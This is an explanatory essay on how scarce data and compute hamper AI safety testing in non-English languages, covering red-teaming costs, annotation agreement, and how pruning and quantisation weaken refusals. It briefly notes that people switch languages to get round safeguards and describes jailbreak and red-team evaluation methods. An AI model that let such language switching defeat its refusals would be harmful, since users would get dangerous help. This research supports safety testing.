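# The low-resource double bind: limited data and limited compute in AI safety research on non-English languages

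## What the double bind is and why safety testing is costly

Researchers face the low-resource double bind when the language they study has little usable data and they have little computing power to study it with. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) introduced the term in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, a study of machine translation from English into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and German. They examined how far one can shrink a translation model before its quality collapses, and did not examine safety.

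Four years later, in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems behave harmfully and how to prevent it. Most of that research concerns English. They argue that test data from fluent speakers is expensive, that access to computing power is uneven, and that datasets which treat a language as uniform miss its dialects and local culture. They say that even testing an existing model, which costs far less than training one, is a heavy burden for researchers in Africa and Southeast Asia.

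Peppin and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Shen and others in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave both harmful answers and irrelevant answers more often in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Some people exploit such gaps by switching languages to get round a safeguard, while others write in their own language and get worse protection without knowing it.

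Kreutzer and Hooker, two of the three people who coined the term, also worked on the 2025 paper, which comes from Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models. The extension to safety is therefore not an independent assessment of the original idea.

### The data half

A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or research attention, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have marked with a judgement, for instance that a sentence is a threat. Unlabelled data is text without these judgements, and models need far more of it than labelled data.

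Most later work starts from a ranking by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed almost 2,500 languages on two axes. For unlabelled data they counted Wikipedia pages. For labelled data they counted datasets in two catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. The languages fell into six groups:

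| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
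| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | Large amounts of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well resourced a language is. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the two catalogues; Somali had 5,500 articles and 2 entries. Money seems to matter, since Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the share of world economic output its speakers produce.

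Population gives some indication of how well resourced a language is. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource and, where population figures existed, compared the ranking by score with the ranking by population. The rank correlation was 0.456, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Basque and Welsh score far above their size because institutions and volunteers have put work into them. Malay has some 250 million speakers by the broadest count but scores only 24. Its low score mostly reflects labelling rather than a shortage of text, because researchers file text from the shared Malay-Indonesian continuum under Indonesian.

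The six classes give a decent rough ordering of languages but describe any single language poorly. The two catalogues used to build them charge fees and lack many datasets. When Ranathunga and de Silva added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh went from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. The classes also group very different languages together. Gujarati, with 56 million native speakers and support in Google Translate, shared class 1 with Gorontalo, which has 1 million speakers and no such support. In Massoud and Ahmadi's newer scores, a language from a higher class outscores one from a lower class in 96% of pairs, but class membership explains only 61% of the variation in scores.

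Other researchers classify languages by volume of text. *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to existing models, calls a language extremely low-resource below 5 million words of web text, low-resource up to 2 billion, and high-resource only above 100 billion. Massoud and Ahmadi also found that only 210 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual benchmarks (standard test sets) they examined. This count may be more useful for safety work, because a language with no standard test of a model's ordinary ability is unlikely to have one for safety.

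Some authors use "low-resource" to mean much more than a lack of data. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that it could refer to politics and money, to people and devices, to data and tools, or to a community's say over what others build for it. One paper on Amharic listed missing datasets, missing computing resources and missing researchers. The first two shortages make up the double bind, and because "low-resource" can refer to either, it is better to discuss them separately.

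### The compute half

Compute means the processors, cloud access and paid model access needed to train, run or test a model. Ahia and colleagues provided the original evidence that compute is scarce in the same places as data. They assigned each of 22 languages to the country with most of its speakers, then plotted the language's data class against the price of one gigabyte of mobile data there as a share of monthly income. Languages with little data tended to belong to countries where going online is expensive relative to income.

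This is suggestive, but phone data prices are only an indirect guide to the price of graphics processors. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) gives more direct evidence by mapping where the big cloud companies keep the processors used for AI. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with hardware suited to training models, a "Compute South" with hardware better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Deserts" with neither. World Bank figures on data centres that rent out space show a similar divide. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

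The World Bank cautions that compute is easily traded across borders, which weakens the whole argument. A researcher in Nairobi can rent a processor in Frankfurt, so the location of the machines is only a partial guide to who can use them. She may instead lack a budget, or a payment method that the provider accepts. Someone who only wants to test models may just need to pay for model access.

### What a safety test involves

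A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Providers charge by the token, so the same content costs more in languages that need more tokens to express it. In a comparison that Peppin and colleagues reprint, ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same sentences in several non-Latin scripts than in Latin script.

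Safety alignment trains models to recognise and decline harmful requests. Developers do most of this training in English and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another, to cover other languages. This transfer has to be checked, usually by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses.

A hypothetical team that wants to know whether four chat models give dangerous help in Hausa must first decide what counts as harm. Categories such as fraud or incitement to violence apply reasonably well across languages, but some harms are local, such as a phrase that insults only people who remember a particular conflict. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, a Cohere project in eight languages, paid native speakers wrote prompts around a list of harm categories, translated them into English, and marked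 each harm as "global" or "local".

Next the team needs prompts. It can have Hausa speakers write them, which captures local harms but makes the results hard to compare with English ones. Or it can adapt an English set, so that the questions are the same in every language. Most teams would like to capture local harms and also compare results across languages.

Adapting existing prompts means translating them, and adversarial prompts are hard to translate because they rely on innuendo, slang or an elaborate pretext. Peppin and colleagues warn that a translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense, in which case a harmless answer reveals nothing about the model's safety. A second speaker therefore has to check the translations. For widely used test sets, Peppin and colleagues recommend having people correct machine translations, though they concede that this costs more.

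Sending the prompts to the models and saving the responses is easier than annotation, in which people label each response. Annotators must judge at least whether the model understood the prompt and whether the response is harmful. The first judgment gives the comprehension rate, the share of prompts that the model visibly understood. The second gives the attack success rate, the share of all adversarial prompts that drew a harmful response.

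An attack success rate can mislead when it is reported without the share of prompts the model understood. Suppose model A understands 150 of 300 Hausa prompts and answers 75 of them harmfully, an attack success rate of 25% of all 300. Model B understands all 300 and answers 90 harmfully, a rate of 30%. A's rate is lower because A understands less Hausa. A gives harmful answers to half of the prompts it understands, compared with 30% for B, so its better score may vanish as its Hausa improves.

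The last step is to settle disagreements, because annotators will disagree. The raw percentage of matching labels flatters them, since two people who both call nearly everything harmless will match most of the time whatever they read. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and pₑ is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

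Suppose two annotators each read the same 200 responses and each mark 20 as harmful. They agree on 180, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say "harmful" in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases and "harmless" in 0.9 × 0.9, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Although the annotators agree on 90 per cent of all responses, only 10 of the 20 that each marked as harmful were also marked by the other.

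A low kappa may mean that the guidelines are vague, that one annotator is careless, or that speakers of the language disagree about what is offensive. Finding out which requires discussion or a third annotator, who may not be available in a language with few annotators. Peppin and colleagues note that in multilingual datasets, including their own Aya dataset, a handful of people often label most of the data for any one language, so one person's outlook can be mistaken for the view of a whole language community.

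A faster alternative to human annotation is LLM-as-judge, in which one language model grades another's responses. This is common practice in English, but Peppin and colleagues expect such judges to be less reliable in lower-resource languages, where they have been trained on less text and fewer people have checked their grades.

### Where the cost comes from

Two multiplications give the size of a test:

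responses = prompts × languages × models

judgements = responses × annotators × questions

With 300 prompts, one language and four models, the Hausa team collects 1,200 responses. If two annotators each answer two questions about every response, they make 4,800 judgements, which takes 40 hours at half a minute each. Ten languages would require 48,000 judgements and 400 hours. If the annotators disagree on one item in ten, someone must also settle 240 disagreements per language. Because these factors multiply, adding a few prompts, one more model or a third annotator can push even a modest study beyond a small budget.

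The multiplication still understates the burden, because it leaves out the work that comes before the first judgement. Some of that work a team does once, whatever the number of languages: the list of harms, the software, the English prompts. The rest comes back with every language it adds. It has to find speakers, check that they are fluent and can stand the material, and train them. It has to put the guidelines into the language, with examples that make sense there. It has to translate the prompts and have someone check them. A rough formula for the total is

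cost = S + L × (R + tP + vJ)

where S is the shared work, L the number of languages, R the recruiting, guidelines and training for one language, t the cost of translating and checking one prompt, P the number of prompts, v the pay for one judgement and J the number of judgements per language.

R, the time spent on recruiting and training, stays the same however small the test is. If R is 60 hours, halving the prompt set saves 20 hours of labelling and some translation time, but none of those 60 hours. Small tests therefore take more hours per judgement. In English, a team can often avoid much of R because annotation firms already have trained workers and the team can copy published guidelines. The first team to test a language has to do all of this work, and the second has to repeat it unless the first publishes its materials.

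### Why the two shortages might compound

A team that lacks only one of the two resources can use the other to compensate. If it has plenty of compute but little data, it can generate synthetic text, machine-translate existing datasets or have a model label data. If it has plenty of data but little compute, it can train a smaller model on well-chosen text. Peppin and colleagues point out that models trained on better data need less compute.

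Each of these remedies draws on the other resource. Generating synthetic text in Hausa requires a model that already writes Hausa well, and automated judging requires one that reads it well. Building such a model takes both text and processor time. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (2024), a paper on training models for Northern Sámi, reports that mainstream models did not support the language, which made artificial training data harder to come by as well. Machine translation helps only partly. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) describes it as a cheap source of raw text that may lack linguistic precision and cultural understanding, both of which a test of harmful speech depends on. Cohere's *The AI Language Gap* (2024) predicted a feedback loop in which languages with capable models get more synthetic data and so still better models, while the rest fall further behind.

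This argument has not yet been tested by measurement, and there are reasons to doubt that the double bind is so strict. Researchers who are short of data and compute don't have to build the strong model themselves. If a large company's general-purpose model becomes good at Hausa, a researcher in Kano can pay to use it by the token, which reduces the compute shortage to a budget expense. Peppin and colleagues also report that, for rare languages, the extra volume from translated and synthetic data outweighed the loss in quality, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of their own case.

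Training a safer Hausa model takes a lot of data and compute, so the argument that the two shortages compound each other initially looks strong. But testing four existing models on 300 prompts takes very little compute. A team that cannot do even that may be short of annotators or money, and free processors would not help it much. Researchers would have to look at actual projects to learn whether a shortage of data, a shortage of compute, or something else stopped them.

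### Which languages are in the double bind

Crossing the two shortages gives four positions:

| | Compute scarce | Compute ample |
|---|---|---|
| **Data scarce** | Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo in Nigeria | Cherokee in the United States |
| **Data ample** | Spanish in Chile | Mandarin in China |

Only the top left is the double bind, where both data and compute are limited. Joshi and colleagues' ranking of languages by available data put Yoruba and Hausa in class 2 and Igbo in class 1, although each has tens of millions of speakers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count in which South Africa was the only African country to host AI processors in the public cloud.

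Cherokee has little data even though it is spoken in the country with the most compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. Cherokee researchers may not have access to these clusters, but access would not increase the number of speakers. Only about 2,000 of some 300,000 Cherokee people speak the language, and Nigatu and colleagues doubt that collecting more data from these speakers would solve the language's problems.

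Chile shows the reverse. Spanish is a class 5 language, and the builders of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, had more than eight terabytes of training data. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that they had $550,000 to spend and built the first version on rented Amazon servers. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, later versions were to run on a $4.5 million supercomputer in the north of the country. But a language's high class label doesn't guarantee enough text for every region that speaks it. The Latam-GPT team still used synthetic datasets to fill gaps in the available information.

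Mandarin is short of neither data nor compute. It is among Joshi and colleagues' seven "Winners", and according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, China, the United States and the European Union together host over half of the world's most powerful data centres. If safety researchers publish little on Mandarin, the double bind cannot be the reason. The same goes for German, French and Japanese. "Non-English" covers all four cells of the table, so an average over non-English languages is weak evidence about the top left cell.

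Each cell in the table also describes a language in a particular place, but speakers of that language may work elsewhere. A Hausa speaker at a well-funded American laboratory is short of data but not compute, while a colleague working on the same language at a university in northern Nigeria may be short of both.

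## The 2021 translation study that named the double bind

Ahia and colleagues' only evidence that data and compute run short in the same places was their chart of mobile data prices, which they treated as a proxy for the cost of access to technology in general. But the chart ties each language to one country, so it leaves out Hausa speakers in Niger and counts only those in Nigeria. National income also hides the gap between a well-funded laboratory and everyone else. And because mobile data is something users buy, its price is a fair guide to whether someone in Kano can download a model or query one online, but a poor guide to whether a university there can train one.

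In their experiments, Ahia and colleagues also assumed that compute is scarce only at deployment, when someone runs the finished model. They did not limit compute for training, which they ran on a cloud unit of Google's AI processors.

### How magnitude pruning works

A trained model is a large collection of numbers called weights. Ahia and colleagues shrank their translation models by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Sparsity is the share that are zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least:

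1. Train the full ("dense") model from random weights for a while.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero.
3. Keep training, so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss. A removed weight still receives updates and can return if it turns out to matter.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the model reaches the target sparsity, then train on without removing more.

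For example, pruning the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05 and −0.02 to 50% sparsity removes the last two. In most of the runs on limited data, Ahia and colleagues began pruning about a quarter of the way through training and stopped with a third of the steps left, so that the model could recover.

Pruning a larger model worked much better than training a small one from the start. On a Yoruba test, a dense "tiny" model with 14 million weights scored 20.4, while a larger model pruned to 4.6 million weights scored 27.4. But pruning requires training the larger model first, so it saves compute only for the people who run the model.

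### What they trained and tested

All the training text came from JW300, a collection of translated magazines published by Jehovah's Witnesses. It had 1.9 million sentence pairs for English to German, about 414,000 each for Yoruba and Igbo, and 212,000 for Hausa. In a second, "limited" setting, the study used 200,000 pairs for each language so that differences between languages would not simply reflect the amount of text.

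The paper describes a standard translation model of 60 million parameters, though its results list 46.1 million for the unpruned version. Ahia and colleagues trained a separate model for each language at eight levels of sparsity: 0, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 and 98%. They also tried three pruning schedules for each language and level. That makes 84 pruned models in the limited setting alone, so a group short of compute would have struggled to run the study.

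The researchers tested the models on frequent sentences from JW300, random sentences from the rest of JW300, and text from other domains, such as software documentation, translations of the Quran, and Wikipedia. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

### What pruning did to translation

Between 50% and 80% sparsity, every language kept at least 95% of its dense score, and Hausa sometimes improved slightly. Quality fell from 90% onwards, and steeply after that. The table gives the percentage of the dense model's BLEU score that each language lost in the limited setting, worked out from the published scores:

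| Language | 90% sparse, frequent | 90%, random | 95%, frequent | 95%, random | 98%, frequent | 98%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 5 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 36 |
| Igbo | 8 | 2 | 14 | 12 | 25 | 29 |
| Hausa | – | 2 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| German | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 29 | 42 |

(The missing Hausa figure looks like a misprint in the paper, since the score at 90% is lower than the score at 95%.)

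Ahia and colleagues conclude that sparsity does disproportionate damage to rare sentences. Their results support this in all four languages at 98% sparsity, but at 90%, Yoruba and Igbo lost more on the frequent sentences. In German, 90% sparsity cut the score on training sentences made of rarer words from 62.0 to 24.9, but on random test sentences of the same kind the sparse model scored slightly higher than the dense one, 23.1 against 22.4. Most of what the pruned model lost was memorised training text, which did not help it translate new sentences.

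Less memorising also seems to explain the most surprising result. In the limited setting, models at 90% sparsity beat their dense versions on text from unfamiliar domains in all four languages. A model trained on a small set of religious magazines learns their peculiarities, and one with fewer weights has less capacity to store them. The advantage disappeared when the German models were trained on all 1.9 million sentences. Some of the test sets were small (one in Yoruba had 120 sentences), but the result is encouraging for languages whose only large body of text is religious.

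Pruning barely changed how people rated the translations. On a six-point scale, raters gave the dense and 90% sparse Yoruba models the same average score, 3.66, on frequent sentences. The German average fell from 4.17 to 4.06, and the Igbo average rose from 3.87 to 3.96. Three people rated each German translation, but only one rated each translation into the African languages, the study's focus, so inter-annotator agreement can't be calculated for them.

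### Compression in today's models

Each of these models translated into a single language. People with weak hardware now mostly want to run general-purpose models that cover dozens of languages, and the usual way to shrink those is quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less exactly. The simplest version uses a scale s:

s = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits and q is the stored whole number. With 4 bits, q ranges from −7 to 7. If the largest weight is 0.70, then s is 0.10. A weight of 0.26 is stored as 3, which stands for 0.30, and a weight of 0.04 is stored as 0. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to roughly a quarter.

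*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "low-resource double bind" to argue that multilingual models have to be light as well as good. Its human raters reacted quite differently from the raters in the 2021 study. After 4-bit quantisation of a model with 103 billion parameters, automatic tests showed a drop of 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while human raters reported drops of 16.0% in Japanese and 16.6% in French on realistic prompts. A team that relies on automatic scores can therefore miss most of the loss in quality.

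For languages with less data, the closest modern counterpart to the 2021 study is *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025), which tested five models on 55 languages. It measured translation quality with COMET, a score assigned by a trained model. When quantized to one common 4-bit format, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.3 points translating into English from French, 1.5 from Japanese, 7.7 from Bengali, and 9.7 from Malayalam. Other formats did less harm, and the two largest models rarely lost more than a point.

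Pruning can do even more damage to a current model. When Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The 2021 models lost almost nothing at that level of pruning. Two differences probably explain this. Ahia and colleagues pruned during training and let the model recover, whereas Wen and colleagues pruned a finished model and did not retrain it. Qwen's languages also share one set of weights, so a method that keeps the weights that matter most overall may remove some that Swahili depends on.

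Much of the Swahili loss was recoverable. On a smaller set of questions, a single worked example in the prompt cut the gap between the full and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. The pruned model also often picked the right answer from a list, so a multiple-choice benchmark would have hidden the problem.

The damage from quantisation does not depend in any simple way on how much data a language has. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports what its title states for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested newer small models and found that 4-bit quantisation lowered the score of one version of Google's Gemma 4 by about 4.3 points in English, 4.8 in Yoruba, 7.1 in Swahili and 11.4 in Arabic, which has far more text than Yoruba or Swahili. The Yoruba score had less room to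 fall, though, because the uncompressed model scored 23% on a test where guessing earns 10%.

Some compression methods first run sample text through the model to decide which weights to protect, and the sample is usually English. Marie and Fujita needed only 10,000 tokens of Bengali to replace it. The change made almost no difference at 4 bits but helped at 2 bits. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that a balanced sample helped a pruned Llama model in Hindi and Marathi but made its Tamil sharply worse.

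### Does compression weaken refusals?

Ahia and colleagues did not test harmful prompts or count refusals, so applying their 2021 findings to safety requires a further argument. Harmful requests are presumably a small part of a model's training data, and harmful requests in Yoruba are a far smaller part. If compression damages performance on rare inputs first, a compressed model could stop refusing harmful requests in Yoruba while its average scores barely change.

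The 2021 results give this only weak support, because the extra damage to less common sentences was clear only at extreme sparsity. Later work supports the part about averages. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and found that a model that keeps its performance does not necessarily keep its safety.

The best multilingual test so far is by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They applied five quantisation methods to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and gave each version the same 315 harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic, three times over. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labelled every response safe, unsafe or invalid, where invalid means unintelligible or irrelevant. Of the methods that left all three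 models usable, a 4-bit one called GPTQ did the most harm. These are the percentages of responses before and after it:

| Model | Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 87.1 → 87.0 | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| | Korean | 81.3 → 74.5 | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 |
| | Arabic | 81.4 → 72.3 | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 |
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9 → 93.4 | 6.9 → 6.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
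| | Korean | 50.9 → 43.9 | 40.8 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.1 |
| | Arabic | 57.1 → 55.8 | 30.3 → 28.9 | 12.4 → 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3 → 78.7 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| | Korean | 15.2 → 6.9 | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 |
| | Arabic | 31.9 → 15.3 | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 |

Qwen is the clearest example of this concern. After compression, its rate of unsafe responses hardly changed in English but rose by about three points in both Korean and Arabic, so the compressed model would have passed an English-only check.

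Llama's Arabic figures look far worse. Safe responses fell by half, but unsafe responses also fell, because the model mostly stopped making sense. Among intelligible responses, the unsafe share rose from 40% to 50%, so the safeguard probably did weaken, though the loss of Arabic ability was much larger. Reporting only the percentage of safe responses would conflate the two effects.

An automatic grader can also err in the opposite direction. One 8-bit method made almost all of Gemma's output gibberish, and on a separate English test the grader scored that gibberish as a 100% attack success rate.

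Milder compression did little harm. With another 8-bit method, Qwen's safe responses rose by about half a point in Korean and Arabic, which is within the variation between runs.

Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a repair that keeps the weights most important for safety and fairness at full precision. Applied to a second 4-bit method, it raised Llama's safe responses in Arabic from 24.7% to 89.1%. That gain is hard to explain, because the uncompressed model reached only 31.9% and protecting weights should at best restore the original. Perhaps the repaired model refuses more requests of every kind in Arabic. The paper checks general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, but that test is in English and cannot rule this out. The repair also keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, so the average weight takes about 11 bits instead of 4, and most of the memory saved by compression is lost.

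Korean and Arabic are not low-resource languages, so the experiment did not test the languages in the double bind. There is some reason to expect worse results in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a 2026 paper on uncompressed models, reports that the models' internal signal that a request is harmful is still present in lower-resource languages but weaker, and that the models often answer anyway. Rounding errors might obscure a weak signal more easily, though this is a guess. Removing weights does not always make a model less safe, however. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), pruning that targeted the weights behind harmful output made safety-trained models refuse more often.

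Running the same test in Yoruba would take a lot of labelling, because each compressed copy of a model has to be tested separately. Three models in six versions each, with 315 prompts in three languages and three runs, would produce about 51,000 responses. At half a minute each, one person would need 425 hours to label them. Al Hakim and colleagues could leave the labelling to Gemini, but a team working in Yoruba would first need fluent speakers to check whether Gemini can judge Yoruba.

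## How many safety papers study languages other than English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 to find out how often safety researchers work on languages other than English. All the papers came from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for research on language processing. Three of the study's five researchers work at Cohere, and one of them, Julia Kreutzer, helped coin the term "low-resource double bind".

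The researchers collected every paper whose abstract contained "safe" or "safety", read them, and removed the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety, which left 218. They noted each paper's topic, the languages it covered and whether it named those languages. When a paper didn't name any, they looked up the datasets it used.

Pairs of annotators labeled four different sets of 20 papers to check how well they agreed. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83 for the topic, 0.81 for whether a paper covered any language besides English, and 0.80 for whether it named its languages. If about a quarter of the papers covered other languages, a kappa of 0.81 means one or two disagreements in every 20 papers. The labels are reliable enough for the totals, but a difference of two or three papers in any one year means little.

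### Is the gap growing?

The yearly counts are below, with the gap and the share worked out from them.

| Year | English only | All others | Gap | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, which is right if it is measured in number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered other papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But their data don't support their claim that the increase is "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research". There were 146 more papers in 2024 than in 2020, and English-only papers accounted for 112 of that increase, or 77%, which is lower than the 86% English-only share in 2020.

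The fall from 86% to 77% is weak evidence of a trend because the 2020 figure is based on only seven papers. The pooled figures are 81% for 2020 to 2022 and 77% for 2023 and 2024. The split between English and everything else hardly changed while the field grew more than twentyfold.

Every English-only paper on a new attack or training method adds a result that someone ought to check in other languages, so the absolute gap between the number of English-only papers and the number that study other languages is a fair measure of the backlog. Evidence that researchers are turning away from other languages would have to come from the share of papers that study them, and the share doesn't support that claim.

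The choice of papers could bias the count in either direction. Yong and colleagues picked ACL venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so the field as a whole may be more focused on English than their figures suggest. But a paper on hate speech in Amharic could easily omit the word "safety", and the search would then miss it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that counted datasets rather than papers and found a similar share. Of its 144 safety datasets, 113 (78.5%) were exclusively in English, compared with 77.5% of Yong and colleagues' papers over all five years.

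### One language among thirty

Chinese comes second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Most other languages appear only in studies that cover many languages. Afrikaans appears in a single paper, alongside roughly 30 other languages. Yong and colleagues mention some exceptions, such as a study of social media disinformation in Bulgarian and one of offensive social media posts in Nepali.

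A study of 30 languages can show that a model behaves worse in Telugu than in French. It is unlikely to explain why, because the team would need speakers of all 30 languages to write prompts about local harms and read the answers. Researchers therefore know less about any particular language than even the count of 35 papers from 2024 suggests.

Most papers on every topic study only English. The gap between English-only papers and the rest is largest for alignment methods and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Almost no papers study privacy or policy in other languages.

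Just over half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mention that they studied English, while every paper on other languages names them. Without that information, a reader can conclude that a safeguard works in general when it works only in English. This would be easy to fix. Authors already tell the conference submission system which languages they studied, and Yong and colleagues suggest making that field public.

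They also found that 25% of papers on a single non-English language appear in workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. They suggest that prestigious conferences may be harder for non-English work to get into, or that workshops are good places for new topics. The whole non-English group has only 49 papers, so the difference amounts to fewer than four papers, which is too small to favor either explanation.

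### Counts from 2026

Later reviews cover 2025 and part of 2026, but none repeats the same count, so the yearly table can't be extended.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. The number of studies rose noticeably from late 2023. Their datasets covered 111 languages, with Chinese again the most frequent after English, followed by French and Italian. They sorted the datasets by Joshi and colleagues' six classes:

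| Class | Datasets with at least one language from the class |
|---|---|
| 5 (includes English) | 89.7% |
| 4 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 48.7% |
| 2 (includes Yoruba and Hausa) | 28.2% |
| 1 (includes Igbo) | 20.5% |
| 0 | 7.7% |

These figures overstate how well datasets cover the lower classes. A dataset counts towards class 1 if it contains any of that class's 222 languages, so the chance that it contains a particular one, such as Igbo, is far lower than 20.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues also left out most papers on a single language because they judged that the methods and findings resembled the rest, so their review can't show whether in-depth studies of one language have become more common.

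Krasnodębska and colleagues sorted 42 of these studies by grading method and found that 26 used only automatic grading, 12 combined it with human grading, and 4 used only human grading. They attribute the rarity of purely human grading to cost.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) wrote the review most closely related to the double bind, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They criticize earlier reviews, including Yong and colleagues', for lacking a formal protocol and grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category. Their search found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a keyword filter cut those to 242. The language model Claude Sonnet then screened them down to 70, of which the researchers kept 50.

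Not all of the 50 studies are about low-resource languages. The criteria include any safety paper that covers a language other than English, or that proposes a method which could apply to one, and the final set includes work on Polish. For African languages, Lemofouet and colleagues list three benchmarks. LSR measures how refusals weaken in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, UbuntuGuard tests models against African policies, and Uhura mostly concerns truthfulness. The first two date from 2026, after Yong and colleagues' count ends.

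The number of African safety benchmarks also depends on what counts as safety. Lemofouet and colleagues leave out AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items for detecting hate speech in 15 African languages, while Mustafa and Wu (2026) include it in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's set, 7 mainly target low-resource languages.

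### How an average can hide a failing language

Studies that cover several languages often report one average score, which can hide how poorly a model does in its weakest language. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with harmlessness scores from *All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four models in ten languages. They report each model's lowest score beside its average. The models are long out of date, but an average can hide low scores for newer models too.

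| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

Vicuna scored 94.0 in English and between 88 and 91 in Chinese, French, German and Spanish, but 43.4 in Arabic, 36.8 in Hindi and 18.4 in Bengali. A 70-point drop in one language lowers a ten-language average by only 7 points and a 50-language average by 1.4.

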